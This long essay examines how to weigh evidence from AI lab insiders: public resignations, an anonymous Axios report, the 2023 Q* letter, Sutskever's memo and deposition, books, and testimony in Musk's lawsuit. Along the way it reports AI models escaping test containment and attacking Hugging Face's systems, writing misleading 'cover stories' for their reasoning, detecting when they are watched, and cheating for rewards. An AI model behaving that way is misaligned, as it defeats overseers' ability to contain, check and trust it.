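Amodei's response to Coxon shows the same difficulty. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he said that AI's growth was a sign of the need to slow down. But as paddo points out, he wrote in his essay that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had suggested temporarily banning that progress. They agree about the danger, but Amodei's position commits Anthropic to much less than Coxon wanted.

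Disclosure rules may also explain some warnings. Nolan notes that both companies must disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the documents they file before selling shares. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. An executive who talks openly about danger shortly before a listing may therefore be acting on legal advice as much as on conscience.

An executive's description of a specific weakness in his own company's models is therefore more informative than his appeal for the whole industry to slow down, and the company's later actions are more informative still. OpenAI's efforts to defeat mandatory audits in several states give good reason to doubt the company's enthusiasm for binding rules, although they don't show that Pachocki was insincere.

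### Five other departures

The best-known resignations since 2024 involved quite different complaints, though news reports often list them together as if everyone who left were making the same one.

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month, which suggests that he objected to how OpenAI was building advanced AI rather than to building it at all. His new employer also benefited from his criticism.

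Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Unlike his later disclosure about the GPT-4 test in India, this prediction about the company's conduct can't be checked until then.

Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, made the argument closest to Coxon's. In January 2025, a couple of months after leaving, he wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and said that no lab had solved alignment. He argued that labs that cut corners would put pressure even on a lab that wanted to be responsible. In a New York Times essay that October, he asked OpenAI to publish evidence for its claim that it had reduced the mental-health risks of ChatGPT. This narrower demand was more useful than his statement of fear because OpenAI could either meet it or refuse.

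Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him as having repeatedly seen how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't say which actions he meant. Gizmodo, which mocked the letter's vagueness, reported that he also listed his successes at the company, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into use. He may have had something specific in mind, but the letter doesn't include enough detail to count as evidence for or against Anthropic.

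Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising. She wrote in the New York Times that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationships, and that an ad business would give the company an incentive to exploit what they had confided. Her complaint had nothing to do with superintelligence, and outsiders can follow up on it by looking at the ads and reading the company's privacy rules.

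It would therefore be wrong to count these as five warnings about runaway AI. Adler and Coxon support each other because they make nearly the same argument. Even if Hitzig is right about advertising, that doesn't strengthen Coxon's argument.

### The employees nobody hears from

Public resignations also suffer from a selection effect, because the people who speak publicly are not typical of lab employees. Employees who are content and stay have little reason to post about it, and newspapers would not report it. Others are worried but stay, and some leave without saying anything because they want another job in the industry, fear breaking an agreement, or had a better offer.

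We can't infer from the number of resignations how many of the remaining staff are worried, because we have no good way of knowing what share of worried employees resign with a public warning. At least two Anthropic researchers, Sharma and Coxon, did so in 2026. If one in 20 worried employees does this, about 40 were worried, but if only one in 500 does, about 1,000 were, which is more than a quarter of the company.

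Coxon's account suggests that many worried people stay. He told TIME that he had discussed his decision with many colleagues, who broadly agreed about the risks. He said they stayed because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation". They had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. However, he was more likely to talk to people who shared his worries, so his colleagues may not be typical either.

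Staying can also be a deliberate choice, and someone who stays may be just as frightened as someone who leaves. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, asks whether Coxon could have done more good by working on the problem from within. As a pretraining researcher four months into the job, he probably couldn't have changed Anthropic's strategy. The argument for staying is much better for Hubinger, who leads an alignment team.

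An open letter from July 2026 is better evidence of what those who stay think. Its signatories asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signatures from staff at frontier labs, and Nolan more than 1,300. Pachocki and co-founders of Anthropic signed, so the concern isn't confined to a few disgruntled people. But signing alongside one's bosses is easy, and the letter doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign believe.

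Labs could reduce this uncertainty by letting an outside organisation run an anonymous survey of everyone who leaves, and by publishing how many gave safety as a main reason.

### Is talk of danger advertising?

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarises the cynical view that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar charge in June 2025, accusing Amodei of presenting AI as so scary that only Anthropic should build it, and Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Fortune, 2025). Huang has a financial interest too, since a slowdown would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips.

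Insiders' behavior suggests that their warnings are not advertising. Kokotajlo has kept warning about AI for more than two years after leaving OpenAI, although we would expect an advertiser to stop once he no longer profited. We would also expect advertisers to be calmer in private than in public, but Coxon says executives are less calm in private. Axios's reporters wrote that the dozens of people they had talked to inside the labs had sounded "increasingly spooked" over several months. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has admitted that he used to hold back in public. This evidence is imperfect, because people who talk to reporters know they have an audience.

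Some of these insiders also believed in the danger before the products existed, so Anthropic's share price wasn't what convinced them. In 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded, Hubinger was the lead author of a paper on how a trained model might pursue goals of its own and deceive its developers. Coxon first read about the danger of superintelligence at school, in a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

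Critics accuse OpenAI of lobbying against mandatory audits, which is a reason to doubt that labs want regulation just to shut out competitors. A company that only wanted to burden small rivals with paperwork would welcome audits. However, a company that wanted weak rules it had helped to write could call for regulation and still oppose audits.

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, the host told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's safety mission "all marketing", and asked for specific examples. One of the best is that Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and held it back. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and took most of the market. Giving up that lead seems unlikely to have been good advertising when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of Anthropic.

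The cynics are right that companies can profit from warnings their staff sincerely believe. In the first week of September, OpenAI released Astra, announced its research intern and published Pachocki's essay, so customers and investors heard about the danger and the achievements together. A company can also choose which sincere employees appear on camera.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist sceptical of the labs, raises a more serious objection than the charge that the warnings are marketing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, he accepts that the staff mean what they say, but suspects that a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology has convinced them that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, Coxon's sacrifice and Hubinger's candour are evidence of how strongly people in that culture hold its beliefs, and their agreement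 adds little evidence that those beliefs are true.

Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow class of agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restrictions, and that the labs could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue. The Hugging Face attack fits his description well. But OpenAI's second escape, in September, happened during training, not in a test of hacking ability, so the problem may be wider than he thinks. Further incident reports could help settle this by showing whether models also break out when nobody has given them the tools or permission to attack anything.

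## Checking press reports built on anonymous sources

An employee who worries about a model but doesn't want to resign or post about it under their own name can talk to a reporter anonymously. Readers could work out how long Jacob Coxon had spent at each lab and roughly what he gave up by leaving, but they can't do this for an unnamed source, so they have to judge the reporting instead.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. A reader without technical knowledge can check a report built on anonymous sources by asking, in this order, how many sources there are and how close they were to the events, whether they are independent of one another, whether the reporter saw documents, what is quoted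 and what is paraphrased, how the company responded, and what the headline adds to the article.

### The sources

Mills cites "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". That is a lot for a story of this kind, so it probably didn't come from one person's grudge or misunderstanding.

Someone can be familiar with a debate without having tested the models. Mills attributes part of the account to people "inside and outside" the two companies, so some of the sources don't work at either, but Mills doesn't say how many. An outsider could be a contractor who tests models for a lab, or a friend who hears about the arguments secondhand. Mills attributes the fear that executives will put profits first to people with "direct knowledge of the implications of releasing these models". This probably means that they know the models well, since nobody can have direct knowledge of the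 effects of a release that hasn't happened.

It is also hard to tell whether the sources are independent. Twenty-five people would provide 25 observations if each had run their own test, but only one if they had all read the same internal memo. Some of what the sources told Axios was already public. Jakub Pachocki had warned in his September essay that models' written reasoning was becoming less reliable, so a source who said something similar in November may have been describing a test or repeating him. It helps that the sources discussed two companies, because Anthropic's staff don't normally see OpenAI's results. Still, researchers at the two companies know each other, and some have worked at both.

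### Documents and quotations

The Axios report contains no test results and cites no internal documents. It doesn't identify the models or say how often they misbehaved. The frequency matters because "difficult to control" could describe a model that ignores its instructions in one test out of ten or in one out of ten thousand, and a company might reasonably release the second model with good monitoring.

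Documents also help when a company disputes a story, because a reporter who has only conversations has no papers to publish in response. After Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the equity provision in OpenAI's exit agreements, Kelsey Piper could publish papers with his signature on them.

Mills quotes one researcher directly but doesn't name the researcher's employer. The researcher said that if developers keep making models much smarter, until they are smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a forecast about models that don't exist yet. Mills writes that today's internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. So the anonymous quotation, although alarming, doesn't support the claim that current models can't be safely released.

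That claim appears only in paraphrase. Reporters often have good reason to paraphrase, because colleagues can recognise a person's phrasing. But readers then cannot tell whether the sources said "we can never release this" or "I would want another two months of testing".

### What the sources saw and what they fear

Mills mixes predictions, opinions about executives, and reports of how the models behave. Public evidence supports some of these much better than others.

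| What the sources told Axios | Kind of claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models are far more powerful than released ones | Observation | Proofs by unreleased models |
| Internal models are hard or impossible to contain in tests | Observation | OpenAI's disclosed escapes in July and September |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" | Observation | Pachocki's more general warning |
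| Smarter models will deceive the people checking them | Forecast | None possible yet |
| Executives will choose profits over safety | Fear about conduct | Mixed |
| The strongest models can't be safely released | Judgement | Depends on test results that nobody has published |

Readers hardly need anonymous sources to check the claim about power. An Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone with the expertise can check a proof. There is also good public evidence that models sometimes escape from tests, although an escape in July is little evidence about a model that staff were testing in November.

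The claim about cover stories would matter most if true. In September, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal complex reasoning. If newer models can do a difficult task while writing a misleading account of how they did it, OpenAI is losing its main method of checking them. The companies could settle the question by publishing how often models write such accounts, and on what kinds of task.

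The fear about profits is harder to test, but there is some evidence against it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. One delay doesn't prove that executives will make the same choice when more money is at stake.

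### What the companies answered

OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The spokesperson may have been referring to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days earlier, which covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face attack had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI had therefore conceded part of what the sources alleged, under its own name, before Axios published its report.

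Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Mills says some people favour labs keeping their best models to themselves and selling only products built with them. The spokesperson's remark about internal models is a good answer to that idea, since an internal research model did much of the damage at Hugging Face.

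Neither company denied that many of its employees have these doubts. Companies often decline to argue with unnamed people, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence. It is slightly stronger evidence in Anthropic's case because the company had recently listed its shares, which gave it a strong reason to contradict a false report that it couldn't safely sell its best work. If the report was true, its lawyers would also have warned it against a denial.

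### Later confirmation and dispute

No named employee of either company seems to have confirmed or disputed the central claim by early December. The closest to a confirmation was Dario Amodei's disclosure of a delay in training, which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The disclosure fits what his spokesperson had told Axios, and he may have meant the same delay, but it doesn't show what his staff believe about releasing the models.

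Amodei's quarrel with Axios that week was over a different story and did not concern whether unreleased models are safe, as Mills (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Someone skimming the headlines could easily mistake it for a denial of the report. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, covers the same argument, in which Amodei accused rival chief executives of sloganeering and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him.

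Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) collected strong reactions to the original article from politicians and activists, including Senator Brian Schatz, who called the alarm "nearly universal". His statement adds no evidence about the models, though he may be right that Congress should act. Representative Greg Casar more usefully suggested that Americans should hear directly from the employees. If Congress called them to testify, people could question them about what they had seen.

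The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) includes named insiders. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said that models are getting better at detecting when people are watching them, which makes their real behaviour harder to test. His statement makes the anonymous account more plausible, but he made it in September, so he can't have been confirming an article that Axios published in late November.

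### What the headlines added

Axios ran the story under more than one headline. In one, employees "fear" that the models are "too unsafe to release", and in another, the models are "too powerful to ever release". The word "ever" goes well beyond the article, which reports that some insiders believe the problem is fixable.

Raw Story's retelling described the staff as "secretly terrified" and put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, as if an employee had said it. The New Voice of Ukraine changed "more than two dozen sources" to "more than 20 interviews". Retellings sometimes also make a story less alarming. The New Voice of Ukraine wrote that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had said there was a "nonzero" chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade, but he had put the chance above 10%.

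### How many employees are worried?

Axios's "many employees" could mean almost any number. Anthropic alone had more than 3,500 staff in October. Suppose, for illustration, that the two companies employ 8,000 people and that Axios spoke to 25 worried employees. Axios could have written the same article whether those 25 were the only worried employees (0.3% of the staff) or half the staff were worried (4,000 people, of whom Axios spoke to one in 160).

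| Share of staff who are worried | Number worried | Share of the worried who spoke to Axios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 63% |
| 5% | 400 | 6% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 0.6% |

The top row is a bit hard to believe, because a reporter would rarely persuade 25 people out of 40 to talk. It could happen if they all knew each other. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers who are outspoken online and have repeatedly clashed with their companies' strategies. Such people are easy for a reporter to find, and they can introduce their friends. The true minimum is also lower than 0.3%, because some of the sources don't work at the labs, and those who do may not all be worried.

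A reporter working on a story about fear looks for frightened people, who are also more likely to return the call. So the share of worried people among 25 sources is probably higher than the share among all employees. A random sample of 25 would be enough for a rough estimate. If 20 of them said they were worried, the true share would very probably be between 59% and 93%.

Axios could narrow the range without exposing anyone by publishing how many employees it approached and how many said they weren't worried. Knowing which departments the sources work in would also help. Most of the 8,000 have probably never tested an unreleased model, and a recruiter's or salesperson's doubts are weak evidence about safety. If only 200 people had tested the strongest models and 20 of the sources were among them, at least 10% of the best-informed staff would be worried.

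An anonymous survey of all staff, run by an outside organisation, would be better still. It should ask something specific, such as whether the respondent would release the company's most capable model within three months under its current safeguards. In August, Anthropic got 1,334 employees to answer questions about AI's abilities, so a survey on this scale is possible.

For now, the nearest substitute is Pacing the Frontier, the July 2026 staff letter about slowing AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first count of signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Anthropic's signatories were equivalent to about 15% of its October workforce, so far more than 0.3% of its staff have some degree of concern.

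The letter shows a minimum level of support only for a fairly mild opinion, though. Someone can want the government to prepare for a slowdown and still think the company's newest model is ready to sell. Both companies endorsed the letter, and The Decoder points out that the signatories' comments show they disagree with one another.

### The letter about Q*

On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters cited anonymous sources in reporting that several researchers had written to the directors before the dismissal. The letter reportedly warned of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters connected it with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve mathematical problems at the level of a primary-school pupil. Some staff were apparently excited because the system seemed to reason its way to correct answers, and they expected it to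 improve with more computing power.

Reuters relied on two unnamed sources. It had not seen the letter, the researchers who supposedly wrote it didn't respond, and OpenAI declined to comment. The headline put the "breakthrough" next to Altman's removal, which suggested that one had caused the other. But in the article, the sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances.

The Verge soon published a contradictory account, also from an unnamed person, who said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had told staff what the media were reporting without commenting on whether it was accurate. Readers had no document against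 which to check either anonymous account.

The project turned out to be real. When the Verge asked Altman about Q* a week later, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak", which implied that real information had got out. But nobody has published the letter, and no director appears to have confirmed receiving it.

The supposed link with Altman's dismissal has held up least well. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. A sceptic might discount this finding because OpenAI released only the summary. But Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove Altman and had no reason to protect the company, has also explained the dismissal differently from the press reports, saying that the board could no longer believe what he told it.

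The Q* research became very important. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry, this time citing an internal document it had seen. That September OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which by most accounts came out of this work. Nobody now thinks o1 threatened humanity. But OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, and Mills says the same method is one reason the 2026 models are hard to control, because they learn to cheat for higher rewards. If Reuters described the worried researchers of 2023 correctly, they were right to be concerned about the technique but expected the danger far too soon.

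A reader of the Reuters story in 2023 would have been right to conclude that OpenAI had promising research on mathematical reasoning, but almost certainly wrong to conclude that the board had fired Altman to stop a dangerous machine.

### Reporting after a confirmed incident

WIRED's August 2026 report on OpenAI's culture started from an event that OpenAI had disclosed the month before, the Hugging Face attack. By then nobody disputed that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and outside investigators were able to examine how. Readers of the Q* story, by contrast, had to rely on unnamed people even to know whether its central event had taken place.

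Confirming that an incident happened doesn't confirm a source's explanation of it. An employee who blames an attack on a culture of haste may be right, but a badly designed test at an otherwise careful company could have led to the same attack. Readers can check the explanation by looking for other evidence of haste, such as earlier warnings that people were too busy to act on. OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have prevented the breach by acting on earlier signals. This supports the complaint about haste, but it would equally support a complaint that teams didn't talk to each other.

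The Axios report falls between the two. It cites confirmed incidents and published proofs as background, but its main claim, about what employees think of models the public has not seen, is as hard to check as the letter about Q*.

### The case for anonymity and its price

Employees have good reason to withhold their names, given OpenAI's October firings, its reported use of ChatGPT to trace leaks, confidentiality agreements and the lack of legal protection for talking to journalists. Even on the Pacing the Frontier letter, which both employers had endorsed, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. If nearly a quarter wouldn't openly sign a letter their bosses supported, it would be unreasonable to expect people to criticise those bosses openly.

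Companies reply that worried staff can use internal channels. Engadget reported that when current and former employees asked for more protection in 2024, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline. A hotline may get a problem fixed, but it doesn't inform the public, and employees may no longer trust the people who read the reports.

Anonymous sources have also given reporters accurate stories about these companies. Unnamed testers described a rushed week of safety tests for GPT-4o, and OpenAI largely accepted their account. If newspapers had insisted on names, the public might never have heard about the rushed tests.

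When a source is anonymous, no one outside the newsroom can test their motive. One of Axios's sources might be a frightened engineer, and another might have lost an internal argument about computing power or want to embarrass a rival team. The sources outside the companies could include competitors and campaigners. Some insiders own shares and may believe that talk of frightening power raises the shares' value. Readers knew about Coxon's remaining OpenAI equity, so they could weigh it against what he said.

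Being wrong also doesn't hurt an anonymous source's public reputation. Musk's missed forecasts are on his record, but if the companies release their strongest models next spring and nothing bad happens, nobody will be able to ask Axios's researcher why the prediction was wrong.

A good reporter makes up for part of this by knowing who the sources are, asking what they stand to gain and leaving out those who seem unreliable. Readers have to trust that Mills did so. The sources can help by giving the reporter specific details that the company has to answer, such as the date of a test, the name of the model and what it did. Details like these can force a company to withdraw a denial, which a claim that many of its employees are worried could not do. Microsoft, for example, denied that it had tested GPT-4 in India, then had to withdraw the denial once it looked again.

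## Using books, memoirs, private notes and court testimony

The Reuters story about Q* was an early attempt to explain why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Since then, two books, a long magazine investigation and a trial have covered the same few days, and three of the four directors who voted to remove him have described the decision under oath. Few decisions inside an AI lab have left so much evidence, so the dismissal is a good case for judging each kind of source.

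### Ranking the sources

One way to rank sources is by what would have stopped the author from being wrong or dishonest. Notes written at the time rank highest, because the author didn't know how things would turn out and couldn't adjust the story to fit. Documents that reporters obtain come next, since their wording is fixed but somebody decided which pages to hand over.

A court witness can be prosecuted for lying and has to answer a hostile lawyer's questions, but may be recalling events from years earlier. A journalist who writes a book has a reputation to protect and has usually interviewed many people, but can leave out whatever doesn't suit the argument. Memoirs deserve the least weight of the three, because often nobody checks them before publication.

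| Source | What keeps it accurate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written at the time | The author doesn't know the outcome | Hearsay, or one side of a quarrel |
| Documents obtained by reporters | Fixed wording, which the company can answer | Whoever supplies them chooses them |
| Testimony under cross-examination | Perjury laws and hostile questions | Faded memory; lawyers choose the questions and exhibits |
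| Reported books | Many interviews and the author's reputation | The author's thesis |
| First-person recollection | Former colleagues may object | Hindsight and self-justification |

The order is only a starting point, because a diary can be excellent evidence of what its author heard on a certain day but poor evidence of whether it was true. Some documents, including the memo that led to Altman's dismissal, belong in more than one row.

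### Sutskever's 52 pages

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another.

In a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) on 1 October 2025, Sutskever explained how he had put the memo together. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

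Sutskever wrote the memo at the time of the events, but he was arguing for a conclusion. He believed the directors should dismiss Altman. He had already told them what he thought of Altman, and they had asked him for screenshots to support it. The screenshots in the memo are therefore better evidence than the sentences he wrote around them.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked where the material had come from. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Eddy went through the people named in the memo and asked whether Sutskever had spoken to them about these events, and he repeatedly said no. He said it hadn't occurred to him, and that he had fully believed what Murati told him.

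The most important example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that month. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about sending the model to the Deployment Safety Board. This was the joint panel with Microsoft that hadn't reviewed the GPT-4 test in India. Under questioning, Sutskever said he hadn't asked Kwon. He didn't know whether the board had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position, adding that he had thought he did at the time.

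On many points in Sutskever's 52-page memo, Murati was the only witness, and Sutskever was passing on what she had told him. A director reading it in November 2023 could easily have assumed that the examples came from many witnesses. Murati may still have been right, since she had taken part in some of the conversations herself. Sutskever also suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he doesn't know whether the directors contacted them.

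In another passage, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. This claim had passed through even more people. Sutskever heard it from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, denies it. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* quotes him explaining that he and his wife, Jessica Livingston, wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay.

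The New Yorker, relying on several Y Combinator partners and on documents from the time, reported that Graham had said something quite different in private. Graham replied that the critical remark attributed to him was only about whether the partners were happy under Altman. Readers can reasonably disagree about who is right, but Sutskever's memo shouldn't sway them, because he had no firsthand knowledge of the matter.

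The memo ranks above the deposition, but readers learned how much of the memo was second-hand only because the other side's lawyer brought this out in the deposition.

### Amodei's notes and the New Yorker

In April 2026 the New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?*, an investigation of more than 16,000 words by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, they drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei made while at OpenAI. They also spoke to more than 100 people and interviewed Altman repeatedly.

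Amodei's notes are valuable because he left OpenAI at the end of 2020, almost three years before Sutskever's memo. He wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", reaching a similar judgement without relying on Murati's screenshots or knowing that the board would later act on the same complaint.

Amodei had his own reasons to be critical, though. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he didn't know the exact conditions Amodei had set, but that they seemed unfair and Altman should have rejected them. Amodei may still be right about Altman despite having lost a struggle over who would run research, but his notes give only one side of the argument.

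The notes are most useful on matters that a contract could confirm. According to the notes, Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019 was that OpenAI promise to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that rival instead. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had gained a veto over OpenAI merging with such a rival. The claim about the veto is far easier to check than his opinion of Altman's character.

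The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team 1% to 2% of its computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20%.

Farrow and Marantz found no single document that settled whether Altman is honest. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the memos contained "a pattern of behavior" that took a very long article to explain. Such a pattern is harder to check than a single event. Farrow gave the example of Altman apparently telling colleagues that he was a champion table-tennis player, then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said it was probably a joke. Reporters who ask 100 people about a man's honesty will collect stories like this about almost anyone, and nobody has put the same questions to 100 colleagues of another chief executive.

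Farrow answers that he had never worked on a story in which so many people raised the same complaint. He said a majority of the sources couldn't rely on what Altman told them. He and Marantz also rejected a good deal of what they heard. Altman's rivals, including intermediaries for Elon Musk, had spread damaging claims about Altman's private life, which the reporters investigated for months and found no evidence for. That care suggests they weren't simply trying to convict him. Farrow said he didn't come away thinking Altman was a villain, and that Altman had talked about being a people-pleaser who avoids conflict.

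### The books by Hao and Hagey

Two journalistic books about OpenAI came out on the same day in May 2025. Karen Hao, who had covered AI since 2018, based one of them, *Empire of AI*, on internal documents and about 300 interviews, roughly half of them with current or former OpenAI staff and a few Microsoft executives. As she discusses in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she spoke to people at every level of the industry, from executives to entry-level workers around the world. OpenAI did not cooperate with her.

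Hao argues that AI companies behave like colonial empires, taking labour, data and natural resources from people who have little say. In late 2025 the blogger Andy Masley pointed out that one of her figures, which compared a planned Google data centre's water use with that of a Chilean town, was about a thousand times too high. Hao acknowledged that the units were wrong and issued a correction.

The mistake has nothing to do with OpenAI's boardroom, so it gives little reason to doubt her account of the dismissal. But it is a typical mistake for a careful writer with a thesis, because people tend to check a shocking number less thoroughly when it fits what they already believe.

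*The Optimist*, by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, is a biography of Altman. He gave her several interviews, and she spoke to some 250 people in all. An author with such access may be tempted to go easy on the subject, although Hagey included plenty that is unflattering to Altman, such as the directors learning about the India test in a corridor. The greater risk with a biography is that it can make events look like the result of one man's character. The directors' inexperience, for example, gets less attention than it would in a history of the board.

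Sutskever's deposition offers a rare chance to check a reported account against a witness. Lawyers showed him a March 2025 article that Hagey had adapted from the book. He confirmed her account that he had been waiting for a time when the board's make-up would allow it to replace Altman. She had also written that he expected OpenAI's employees to cheer when Altman left, but he said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

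He had never spoken to Hagey for the article, so she must have learned about his expectations from other people or from documents. The sentence he confirmed describes a plan he could have discussed with others, and the one he corrected describes a private feeling. Two sentences are too few to judge the book by, but when a reported book describes what somebody thought, it helps to check whether that person talked to the author.

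Hao and the New Yorker both quote Sutskever as saying that Altman shouldn't be the one with his finger on the button. The two works may have got the remark from the same person or notes, so finding it in both does little to confirm it.

### Former staff in their own words

Few people from the frontier labs have written book-length memoirs. One of the closest to a memoir is *The Coming Wave* (2023) by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, but most of it is an argument about controlling technology. Insiders have mainly published essays and given interviews, often within weeks of leaving.

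Calvin French-Owen's July 2025 essay *Reflections on OpenAI* is one of the most useful accounts because he had no obvious grievance. He spent about a year at the company and helped launch its coding agent, Codex. He wrote that more people worked on safety there than critics' accounts might suggest. He said most of that work concerned practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm, biological weapons and attempts to trick the models, and less of it dealt with AI seeking power or rapidly improving itself. He also said OpenAI published little of its staff's work.

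French-Owen's account doesn't contradict Leike's complaint about computing power. A company can employ many people to stop a chatbot from helping a poisoner and still give too little computing power to the team that studies superintelligence. French-Owen arrived in the month Leike left, so he couldn't compare the company with how it was before. He also built products, so he saw the safety teams from outside.

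Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until the company closed it in 2024, and Musk's lawyers later called her as a witness. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. She could have taken another job there but saw nowhere to do the work she cared about. She and French-Owen were at OpenAI in the same months, and both may have described it accurately, since he counted the people working on safety while she was looking for a particular kind of safety work.

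First-person accounts are weakest when authors have to explain their own failures. In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman called his dismissal "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He accepts some of the blame but doesn't admit to any specific act, so nobody can check his account of his own part.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company, claiming they had betrayed a charity to enrich themselves. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Reuters put the damages he was seeking from OpenAI and Microsoft at $150 billion, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

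The threat of prosecution for perjury best deters lying when witnesses make specific claims. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that when Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with what his former colleagues had said about him, he answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". If he sincerely believes that, he can't be prosecuted for saying it, even if he is wrong. Murati's most damaging testimony was more specific. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no".

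Lawyers also decide which documents a witness sees. At the end of Sutskever's deposition, Eddy objected that Musk's side had given the witness exhibits with passages already highlighted, while the other lawyers got clean copies. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, agreed that the highlighting wasn't in the originals. Highlighting can draw a witness's attention to some sentences and away from others, though Sutskever may well have given the same answers without it.

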